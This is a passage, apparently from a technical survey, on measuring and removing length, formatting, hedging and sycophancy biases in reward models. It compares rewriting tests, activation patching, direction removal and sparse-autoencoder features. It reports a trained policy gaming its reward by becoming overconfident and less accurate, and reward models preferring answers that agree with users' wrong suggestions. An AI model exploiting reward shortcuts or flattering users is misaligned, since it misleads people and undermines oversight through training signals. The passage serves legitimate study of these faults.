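| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 72.0 / 75.7 / 75.1 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

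Ordinary data produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench for every model. Targeted data did clearly better on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, which suggests that the candidates include real weaknesses. However, targeted data was never better than ordinary data in the style category. The Skywork model hardly changed. A stronger test of the explanations would be to inject biases that failed the filter and see whether training against those helps as much.

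### Telling an effect from chance

A change in average reward after rewriting could be due to the particular responses in the sample. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a statistical test for this. For each preference pair, it calculates the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen response before and after a perturbation. Under the null hypothesis, the perturbation makes no systematic difference, and each change is as likely to be positive as negative.

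Suppose the probability falls by 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 in four pairs. There are 16 ways to assign signs to these four numbers, and only one gives an average fall as large as the observed one. The p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so four pairs aren't enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even when all of them point the same way. With hundreds of pairs, Zang and colleagues sample B random sign assignments and use

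p = (c + 1) / (B + 1),

where c is the number of assignments with a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. They also report an effect size, the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes, because a large enough sample can make a trivial fall statistically significant.

They applied ten perturbations to 26 models on the chat, mathematics, code and safety parts of RM-Bench. That makes 260 tests for chat alone, and if no perturbation had any effect, about 13 of them would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. They therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

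In the chat part, longer and more detailed responses significantly lowered confidence in the chosen response for 4 of the 26 models, Markdown formatting did so for 9, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Every rewrite used by the other methods in this section also changes some words. If new wording alone can shift a model's preferences, a single rewrite for length can't show that length caused the shift.

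Despite the low count for length, the other 22 models may still have a length bias, because Zang and colleagues perturb both responses in a pair. If a model adds 0.01 points per token and both responses grow by 200 tokens, both scores rise by 2 and the preference probability stays the same. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't count greater confidence in the chosen response as a weakness. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in this way when responses were longer (effect size −0.38). The procedure measures whether a model's judgements survive a change of style, not whether the model rewards the style. To test for that reward, the same sign-flipping test could be applied to the differences from a double rewrite.

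Zang and colleagues also tested whether their risk score predicts problems in training. They took five reward models with low scores and five with high ones, and used each to train one policy on ordinary data and another on perturbed data. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and its perturbed policy's win rate against the ordinary one was −0.88. For the change in the reward model's accuracy under perturbation, the correlation with the win rate was only −0.26. Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The risk score also covers all kinds of perturbation, so the result is weak evidence about length in particular.

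### When content changes with length

Double rewriting addresses the rewriter's own style, RewardExplainer is used to look for attributes that nobody listed, and the permutation test accounts for chance. None of them ensures that a longer response has the same content as a shorter one. In one of Zang and colleagues' examples, the original text correctly gives the 23rd of a month that starts on a Monday as a Tuesday, but the extended version gives Wednesday, so a lower reward score for the longer text would be right.

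One can separate the two by asking for two longer versions, one that adds only padding and one that adds information. Take the earlier hypothetical model that gives 0.5 points per correct fact and 0.01 per word:

| Version | Facts | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Padded | 3 | 100 | 2.5 |
| More informative | 5 | 100 | 3.5 |

The padded version scores 0.4 points higher than the original, which is the effect of 40 extra words. The informative version is as long as the padded one and scores 1.0 points higher still, which is the effect of two extra facts. A rewriter asked only for a longer answer would mix padding with new facts, so the estimated effect of length could fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

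This design requires checking the facts in each version, for instance by having people or a second language model list the claims. Padding also usually makes the writing worse, which confounds the effect of length. If the model adds 0.4 points for length but subtracts 0.4 for repetition, the padded version scores the same as the original and the comparison shows no reward for length. Using several kinds of padding, such as repeated passages, wordier phrasing and irrelevant but well-written sentences, makes it less likely that a single penalty hides the effect in every version.

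## Splitting the reward score among layers and directions inside the model

Controlled rewriting can show that a reward model scores longer answers higher, but not which parts of the network produce the difference. One can start to identify them by calculating how much each part adds to the reward.

### One term per sublayer

Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. In a model with 32 layers, the state at the last token ends up as

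h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂,

where e is the token's embedding and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP in layer l. The reward head takes the dot product with w, which gives

r = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂ + b.

For two responses to the same prompt, b cancels. The embedding term also cancels if both responses end with the same token, which leaves 64 differences that add up to D.

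Many models rescale the state before it reaches the head. Llama models, for example, divide h by its root-mean-square size s, so the terms add up to the reward only if each is also divided by s. Suppose an MLP's output gives w·m = 10 in both responses, but s is 2.0 for one and 2.5 for the other. After rescaling, the MLP's terms are 5 and 4, so the split attributes 1 point of the reward difference to the MLP, even though w·m is the same. Nadaf's *reward-lens* library omits this rescaling from its projections, so its terms are only approximately in units of reward.

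### The last MLPs dominate the split

Nadaf computed the split for about 695 preference pairs on each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. On both models, the last MLP's term was among the ten largest in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. On Skywork, the terms of other MLPs in the last four layers were among the ten largest nearly as often.

This tells us little about shortcuts, because mostly the same sublayers dominate whatever the pairs are about. Any two of the four categories (the fourth is verbosity) shared at least nine of their ten most important sublayers in Skywork, and six to eight in ArmoRM. If length and correctness both raise the score through the last MLP, a large term for that MLP doesn't show which of them raised it.

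The library can also apply the reward head to the running sum after each layer. On Skywork, the score difference between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, and at 93% for the verbosity pairs. On ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%. Training fits the reward head to the final state, so a preference that earlier layers represent in another direction doesn't show up until a later layer converts it. The Skywork result therefore doesn't establish that the model's preferences form that late.

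### Activation patching

The split measures what each sublayer adds to the final state. Activation patching shows what happens without a sublayer's normal output. The experimenter runs the model on the chosen response, replaces one sublayer's output with its output for the rejected response, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records how far the reward falls. This tests whether the sublayer is necessary for the high score. Patching from the chosen response into the rejected one tests whether the sublayer is sufficient to raise a low score.

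A toy network with three sublayers shows how contribution and necessity can differ. An early attention sublayer writes a signal of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, in a direction that doesn't affect the reward. MLP A then adds 3 points if the signal is 1. MLP B adds whatever brings the total to 4 points if the signal is 1, and to 0 if the signal is 0.

| Sublayer | Contribution to the difference | Fall in reward after patching |
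|---|---|---|
| Early attention | 0 | 4 |
| MLP A | 3 | 0 |
| MLP B | 1 | 1 |

Patching the early sublayer removes the signal and therefore the entire reward, although the sublayer contributes nothing directly. Patching MLP A has no effect because MLP B compensates. Direct contributions and patching effects rank the sublayers in opposite orders, and both measures are correct. The contributions add up to the reward difference of 4, but the patching effects add up to 5 because patching doesn't divide the difference among the sublayers.

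### A comparison on one pair per category

Nadaf compared the two measures across all 64 sublayers by rank correlation:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the MLPs in the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention in the first layer (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects. Nadaf concludes that splitting the score this way is useful for exploration but can't support causal claims.

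Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category. Patching all 64 sublayers took about half an hour per pair, so 200 pairs would take around 100 hours. Nadaf's p-values concern the 64 sublayers within one pair and don't indicate whether another pair would give a similar result.

The way the library patches responses of different lengths is a more serious problem. It copies activations only at positions that both responses have. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. Only that token's state reaches the reward head, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If the rejected response is longer, the chosen response's last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected one. This is a likelier explanation for the small effects of late MLPs than redundancy, which Nadaf proposes and which does occur with MLP A in the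 toy network, because no layer comes after the last MLP to make up for its loss.

Early layers don't have this problem, because later attention sublayers can carry a change at any position to the last token. The method therefore favours early layers whatever the model does. It may also exaggerate their effects, since patching the first MLP gives the model the processed form of different words. That patch lowered the score by 30.31 points, nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between two responses in the helpfulness category. A drop this large looks more like damage from a garbled input than the loss of a preference.

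Copying from the last token of one response to the last token of the other would be a fairer comparison. It would also help check the software, because patching the last MLP should then change the reward by exactly that MLP's term in the split, apart from the change in s. The library also weights ArmoRM's objectives equally and ignores the prompt-dependent weights, so it doesn't split ArmoRM's actual score.

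The toy network is enough to establish that contribution and necessity can differ. How much they differ in real reward models remains unknown.

### A verbosity direction that raises the reward

An attribute such as verbosity can correspond to a direction in the hidden state rather than to a layer. Nadaf's library finds such directions from pairs of examples, one with the attribute and one without. It takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, averages the differences, and scales the result to length 1. It then measures the cosine of the angle between this direction, v, and the reward head's weight vector, w. Finally, it adds multiples of v to the hidden state and records the change in reward.

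| Direction (Skywork) | Cosine with w | Reward per unit of v added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Adding verbosity raises Skywork's reward. But when Nadaf tested Skywork on three pairs of answers with the same content, one three to four times as long as the other, it tended to score the longer answer lower (effect size −1.13). With only three pairs, an effect of that size has a p-value of about 0.2.

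The two results conflict less than they seem to. By default, the library takes its directions from the final layer. There, apart from the rescaling by s, w·v equals the average reward of the verbose examples minus that of the others, divided by the norm of the average difference vector. A positive cosine therefore means only that the verbose examples scored higher on average. The conflict is between two sets of example pairs, and the examples within each verbosity pair may differ in more than length. Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet both have positive cosines, which suggests that the examples with an attribute share something else that Skywork rewards, such as fuller sentences.

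The reward per unit added looks like causal evidence, but it adds almost nothing to the cosine. Adding αv to the final state changes the reward by

α(w·v) = α · ‖w‖ · cosine,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Every direction should then have the same ratio of slope to cosine, and the ratios in the table stay between 2.82 and 2.95. The straight lines that Nadaf reports for Skywork follow from the same algebra, so they aren't evidence that the model represents these concepts linearly. Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the later layers would then have to turn it into reward.

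### The reversed length bias

Fein and colleagues examined length with many more examples and five reward models. Four of the models are recent. Three of these are second-generation Skywork models, one built on Llama and two on Qwen, and the fourth is an AllenAI model built on Llama. The fifth is the older DeBERTa model whose correlation with length they removed, as described earlier.

They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve each GSM8K problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. Each cell gives this accuracy before and after they removed a length direction from the model's final state:

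| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% / 78.9% | 67.5% / 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% / 75.3% | 67.7% / 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but when the correct solution is much longer, it picks that solution 84% of the time. The four recent models do worse by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of these models curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

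The reversal seems to be limited to some kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts, the four recent models' rewards correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), though this correlation pools answers to different prompts. Fein and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, using 64 solutions that a small Llama model wrote for each GSM8K question. On these, the recent models' rewards were almost uncorrelated with length (−0.02 to 0.03). The style of the verbose rewrites, or extreme length, may therefore lower the scores, rather than every additional word.

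The rewrites could also contain mistakes or repetition, which would partly justify a lower score. Testing verbose versions of the incorrect solutions would help settle this. If the models penalise verbosity itself, they should become more accurate when only the incorrect solution is verbose.

### Removing a direction

The length direction of Fein and colleagues is the difference between the average final states of the verbose and concise correct solutions, scaled to length 1. Call this difference-of-means direction p. They remove it from every state:

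h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The number p·h measures how far the state extends along p, and α sets the strength of the removal. With a linear reward head, the reward changes by

w·h′ − w·h = −α(p·h)(w·p),

which at full strength (α = 1) is −(p·h)(w·p). The reward therefore changes only if the state has a component along p and the head gives that direction some weight.

Suppose w·p is 0.5, and p·h averages 2 for concise solutions and 6 for verbose ones. Removing p lowers the average reward by 1 point for concise solutions and by 3 for verbose ones, so the verbose solutions lose a 2-point advantage. If w·p is −0.5 instead, removing p raises the average rewards by 1 and 3 points, which removes a 2-point disadvantage for the verbose solutions. The same operation can therefore correct both DeBERTa and the recent models.

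In both cases, the average rewards of the two groups necessarily become exactly equal. Before the removal, the gap between the averages is w·(average verbose state − average concise state). The vector in brackets is a multiple of p, so removing the component along p reduces the gap to zero. This would happen whatever the two groups differed in, including quality. The narrower gaps in the table come from separate test questions, but these are of the same kind as those used to compute p, so they are only slightly stronger evidence that p represents length.

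Replacing w with w − (w·p)p gives the same rewards without changing the hidden state, so the removal amounts to an edit to the reward head. It doesn't affect the layers that compute length or verbosity, and it doesn't show where in the network that computation happens.

### Effects on other data

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues report that accuracy is statistically no worse than before, but their test allows a loss of up to 5 points. That is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

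On the same benchmark, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared for DeBERTa but rose for all four recent models. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected this increase, because removing a penalty on verbosity should raise the scores of long answers. Someone who judged the method by this correlation alone would conclude that it had made the four models more biased.

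Best-of-n selection is closer to how developers use reward models. To build new directions for this test, Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 293 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and compared the two longest with the two shortest. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. The win rate in the table compares choices after the removal with the original choices and is statistically corrected for length.

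| Reward model | Correlation with length within prompts, before | After | Win rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The correlation moved towards zero for every model, but the AllenAI model's choices got worse, probably because its direction contained something useful besides length. On GSM8K, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other models changed by at most 0.2 points.

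For comparison, they tested the length curve of Huang and colleagues, described in the section on length and formatting. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation across pooled prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size was 0.116, slightly more than the original 0.10. This confirms that a correction for pooled prompts can fail to reduce the length effect within prompts, which is the one that matters when a reward model is used to choose among answers to one prompt.

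A policy trained on a corrected reward may also learn to exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reward from a Skywork model minus a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. According to the paper, the pressure to obtain reward shifted from length to confidence because hedging takes words. Removing a direction inside the reward model could have the same side effect, although this experiment only subtracted a penalty.

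### Biases that resisted removal

The method also worked for hedging. Before the removal, the hedging phrase quoted earlier lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the reward model. Afterwards, the effect was between −4 and 2 points. But the removal also weakened a reasonable preference. The Skywork Llama model had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on GSM8K questions it got right. After the removal, it did so only 60% of the time.

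Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, and added a suggested wrong answer to the user's message. The models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement with the user reduced this in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. For the Skywork Qwen 8B model on BigBench questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, removing the direction increased agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

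The trade-off arises partly because the change in reward depends on p·h. Removing a direction that represents agreement therefore changes the scores of all agreeing answers, whether or not the user is right. A separate direction for harmful agreement would avoid this, but classifiers could barely distinguish harmful from helpful agreement in the final states.

Fein and colleagues also count a preference for the style of particular language models among the biases that are hard to remove. They measured how likely a response is under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

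Their evidence that style is more complex than length is less convincing. In one test, they trained a classifier to detect each attribute from the final state, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. After the removal, the AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, so style was no easier to detect than length. Style was also harder to detect before the removal, but that doesn't show that it is spread over many directions.

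### From a direction to a shortcut

Even a classifier that detects length perfectly from the final state doesn't show that the reward depends on length, since w may give that information no weight. In the test just described, length was easiest to detect in the four recent models, with AUCs of at least 0.996, and hardest in DeBERTa (0.837), which had by far the largest bias. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of about 72% to 82% for classifiers trained to separate succinct from verbose responses using the final states of various reward models. Three quite different models scored exactly 82.2%, which could be the share of the more common label.

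Removing a direction is stronger evidence, because if the reward changes, the head must have given weight to that part of the state. Calling this a shortcut also requires knowing what the direction represents. The length direction may include any explanation that the verbose solutions added, as well as the number of tokens and the wordy style. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore describes such corrections as associational, not causal.

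Testing a direction on new data helps to show what it represents. For DeBERTa, the direction from mathematics solutions also worked on RewardBench 2, so it must represent something common to many kinds of long text. The evidence is weaker for the recent models, because the changes outside mathematics were small and the AlpacaEval test used new directions instead of the ones from mathematics.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because if a bias remains after one direction is removed, the model may represent the attribute along several directions. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77 after the first removal.

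Comparing a direction with others would show whether removing it has an unusual effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, and the cosine for Nadaf's verbosity direction, 0.323, is about 20 times as large. But a random direction is an easy standard to beat, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. A fairer comparison would apply the same difference-of-means method to a split that shouldn't matter, such as whether an answer begins with a vowel.

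The planted length preference proposed earlier would allow a more direct test, in which one builds a direction from verbose rewrites and removes it from both the planted and the control model. In the planted model, this should cancel the known reward for length, even in answers lengthened in other ways. The score difference between long and short versions should hardly change in the control model.

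## Neurons and sparse features that respond to length and formatting

Fein and colleagues needed matched groups of concise and verbose solutions to find their length direction. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without such groups. They hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a bold marker or an apology.

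### From an activation to a list of features

For an activation h, the autoencoder's encoder computes a list of feature activations z, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c,

where dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j and c is a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the K largest activations.

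If the autoencoder works on the final hidden state, the reward splits exactly into

r = Σ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·(h − ĥ) + w·c + b.

Each feature's contribution to the reward is its activation times the dot product of its direction d with the reward head's weights w. If a feature for bold text has an activation of 2 in response A and 0 in response B, and w·d is 0.15, it adds 0.3 points to A's lead over B. The constant terms cancel, but the reconstruction errors h − ĥ usually don't, so part of the lead may not be attributable to any feature.

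For a feature in an earlier layer, this projection leaves out what the later layers do. Multiplying zⱼdⱼ by the gradient of the reward at that layer gives a quick estimate for all features at once, with the same weaknesses as gradient times input. The direct test is to switch the feature off, run the later layers, and record the new reward.

To switch off a feature, one can either subtract zⱼdⱼ from the real activation or replace the whole activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature. The second method also discards the reconstruction error. Suppose a response scores 2.0 normally, 1.3 when the full reconstruction replaces the activation, and 1.1 when the reconstruction lacks the bold feature. The feature's effect is then 0.2 points, and the other 0.7 points of the drop come from discarding the reconstruction error.

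### Thanks, apologies and web addresses

An early, informal experiment applied this method to a reward model based on GPT-J, an older open language model. The experimenters trained autoencoders on six layers, with 32,000 features each. They took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward differences from a public Anthropic dataset, used gradients to pick 300 candidate features, and switched these off one at a time.

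Several features that lowered the reward responded to "I don't know", to repeated text, or to pieces of web addresses. Others raised the reward when the response contained an exchange of thanks or conceded that the user was right. Switching off the "I don't know" feature in one response raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The experimenters also wrote new responses to test their interpretations. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, even though the user had not thanked the model.

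Switching off these features often closed only part of the gap in reward. For web addresses, switching off the five most important features still left a gap. Other features may have carried the same information, or the test responses may have differed in some other way, such as punctuation.

Readers of the experiment found the features surprisingly superficial, because a blanket penalty on web addresses poorly reflects what people want. The experimenters blamed an old model and inconsistent preference data. The short, artificial test responses may also have made the model look cruder than it is on ordinary text. One reader objected that developers already find such faults by reading and editing high-scoring responses, and that this simpler method had revealed a preference for length. The experimenters replied that features can also expose unintended changes in an edited response, such as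 the loss of the final full stop when someone shortens a text. This would help check counterfactual rewrites.

### Switching off ten Markdown features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features to reduce a formatting bias in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked a language model to write answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, 125 each for code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. These pairs isolate formatting better than most rewrites do, but not perfectly. In the example pair they print, the plain version is also missing the words of a heading, "Planning Tips".

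They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each text and took the difference between the Markdown and plain versions. Their strength-stability score divides the average difference by its variance across the pairs, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

score = strength / (variance + ε).

A feature with a strength of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with a strength of 0.9 and a variance of 0.6 scores about 1.5. The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it may also affect the ranking. If the average differences range from −1 to 1, a feature that hardly reacts to Markdown gets a rescaled strength of about 0.5. Its variance is close to zero, so a very small ε would give it a very large score.

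The score finds features that respond to Markdown, but it doesn't use the reward, so only the later intervention tests whether the reward depends on those features. Averaging over tokens also makes the method miss some length features. A feature with an activation of 1 on every token averages 1 whether the text has 100 tokens or 300, so it would show no difference.

Sun and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring features. In the layers containing these features, they replaced the activations with reconstructions that left the features out. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the change. The more elaborate style belongs to the correct response in the Easy comparisons and to the incorrect one in the Hard comparisons.

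| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9% / 83.9% | 74.9% / 74.1% | 47.3% / 56.5% |
| QRM | 87.8% / 81.1% | 73.4% / 71.2% | 47.5% / 54.9% |
| URM | 83.9% / 78.3% | 73.7% / 73.0% | 53.7% / 61.0% |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5% / 81.3% | 73.3% / 71.8% | 51.0% / 54.4% |
| AllenAI, from the instruction-tuned model | 90.7% / 87.1% | 75.8% / 75.1% | 43.8% / 50.1% |
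| Tulu 3 | 91.9% / 86.4% | 73.8% / 73.6% | 33.9% / 44.2% |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy, as expected from weakening a formatting shortcut that helps on Easy and hurts on Hard. Accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, should stay the same, and it fell by only 1.0 point. Damage to the model alone would pull all three accuracies towards 50%, so it can't explain why accuracy on Hard rose above 50% for several models while accuracy on Normal barely changed.

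The gain on Hard can exceed the loss on Easy even if the model becomes no better at judging content. Suppose correctness adds 1.1 to the log odds that the model prefers a response, and an elaborate style adds another 1.1. Accuracy is then 90% on Easy, 75% on Normal and 50% on Hard. Halving the style effect changes these to 84%, 75% and 63%, which raises the average from about 72% to 74%. The small increase in average accuracy for four of the six models is therefore not evidence that they judge content better.

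The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 29, so most of the style effect remained. This is unsurprising because one of the three Hard comparisons compares a concise answer with a longer one in plain text, where there is no Markdown to ignore.

Two smaller tests extend the result. On a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised the Hard score by 5.7 points and lowered the Easy score by 4.3. To test politeness, Sun and colleagues added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses in 200 pairs, which lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%, but these changes amount to only nine and ten pairs.

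### What the early-layer features detect

Most of the 100 highest-scoring candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow layers encode format bias. However, they searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders reconstructed later activations poorly. The results therefore can't show that later layers lack formatting features.

A feature that detects a format also doesn't necessarily cause the model to reward it. One layer-0 feature responds to double asterisks everywhere, even where they don't mark bold text. Switching it off may only make the asterisks harder for later layers to detect, while whatever turns bold text into reward stays intact. Similarly, the early attention sublayer in the previous section's toy network supplied a signal that later parts rewarded. A useful comparison would be to delete the Markdown from every response before scoring it,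 which needs no autoencoder.

The printed examples also show why automatic descriptions of features need checking. A language model described one layer-3 feature as responding to programming functions and data structures, but the feature's strongest examples include asterisks and underscores used for emphasis in ordinary prose. Another feature responds to headings and code blocks in software documentation, so removing it could discard some information about the subject as well as the formatting.

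### Reconstruction error and features from another model

The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the base language model, not on the reward models. They represent each state of 4,096 numbers using 131,072 possible features. In layers 0 to 9 of the reward model, about 34 to 50 features were active at once, and reconstruction alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer.

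An equal change in both responses would cancel out, but an unequal one could change which response wins. Sun and colleagues don't appear to report RM-Bench accuracy with reconstruction alone or with ten random features switched off. Some of their other experiments partly fill this gap. When they chose the features using only 50 pairs, three of the ten matched the standard set. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points on Easy and 4.6 on Normal, and rose by only 0.8 on Hard. Reconstruction with an arbitrary set of features switched off therefore doesn't always produce the large gain on Hard, although the affected layers may have differed.

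With 100 pairs, six of the ten features matched, yet accuracy on Hard rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the standard set. A few features seem to account for most of the effect. Switching off more features, up to 50, brought the accuracies on Easy and Hard closer together, while accuracy on Normal stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. This gradual change is good evidence that the selected features cause at least part of the result.

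Features found on one model worked less well on others than each model's own features did. When Sun and colleagues applied the ten features found on Skywork to the other five models, accuracy rose by an average of 12.1 points on Hard but fell by 17.7 on Easy and 3.6 on Normal. Overall accuracy fell by 3.1 points, compared with a rise of 0.3 using each model's own features. On Tulu 3, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard, so the model became more accurate when the correct response had the plainer style than when it didn't.

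Sun and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the models share a representation of formatting. This is plausible because they all descend from the same base model, and two were further trained from Skywork reward models. But the size of the side effects shows that the models use this representation differently, so developers would need to test a fixed list of features on each model.

### Why subtracting an average difference failed

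To test whether the sparse features were necessary, Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler intervention. In each target layer, they computed the average difference d between the activations for Markdown and plain text, and subtracted it from the hidden states:

h′ = h − d.

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing, because d mixes formatting with information about quality. However, removing a length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.8 points in the work of Fein and colleagues, without any autoencoder. The interventions differ in more than sparsity:

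| Intervention | Where it acts | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average difference | Several layers | The same vector from every state, whether or not the text contains Markdown |
| Switching off features | Up to ten early layers | Each feature in proportion to its activation, plus the reconstruction error |
| Removing one direction | Final state of the last token | The state's own component along the direction |

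Subtracting a constant vector d can't remove a preference the way removing a direction does. At the final state, it would lower every score by w·d and, apart from rescaling, leave all preferences unchanged. In earlier layers, it shifts plain text and Markdown equally, and the effect on preferences depends on how later layers respond to these unusual states.

Subtracting d at successive layers probably made the problem worse, because the residual stream carries each layer's change forward and a later layer's d already includes the earlier differences. If ten successive layers had the same d and passed every change on intact, the total shift at the last layer would be ten times the intended one.

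The results for Skywork fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard. A model choosing at random would score near 50% on both, so the subtraction seems to have given Skywork a strong preference for plain text. A fairer comparison would remove the component along d once, in one of the layers where the feature method acts.

### Setting correlated neurons to their medians

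Individual neurons are an alternative to learned features. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons related to the five style measures introduced at the start, which include response length and bold markers. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 examples from RewardBench to compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation at the last token and each style measure. It then fixes the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations at their median activations, so their activations no longer differ between responses.

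CIRM tuned the number of neurons per bias by a search on the same 500 examples. It fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. The next table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for CIRM and for the length curve of Huang and colleagues, which adjusts only the final scores.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% |
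| GRM, CIRM | 86.18% | 71.87% | 47.59% |
| GRM, length curve | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% |
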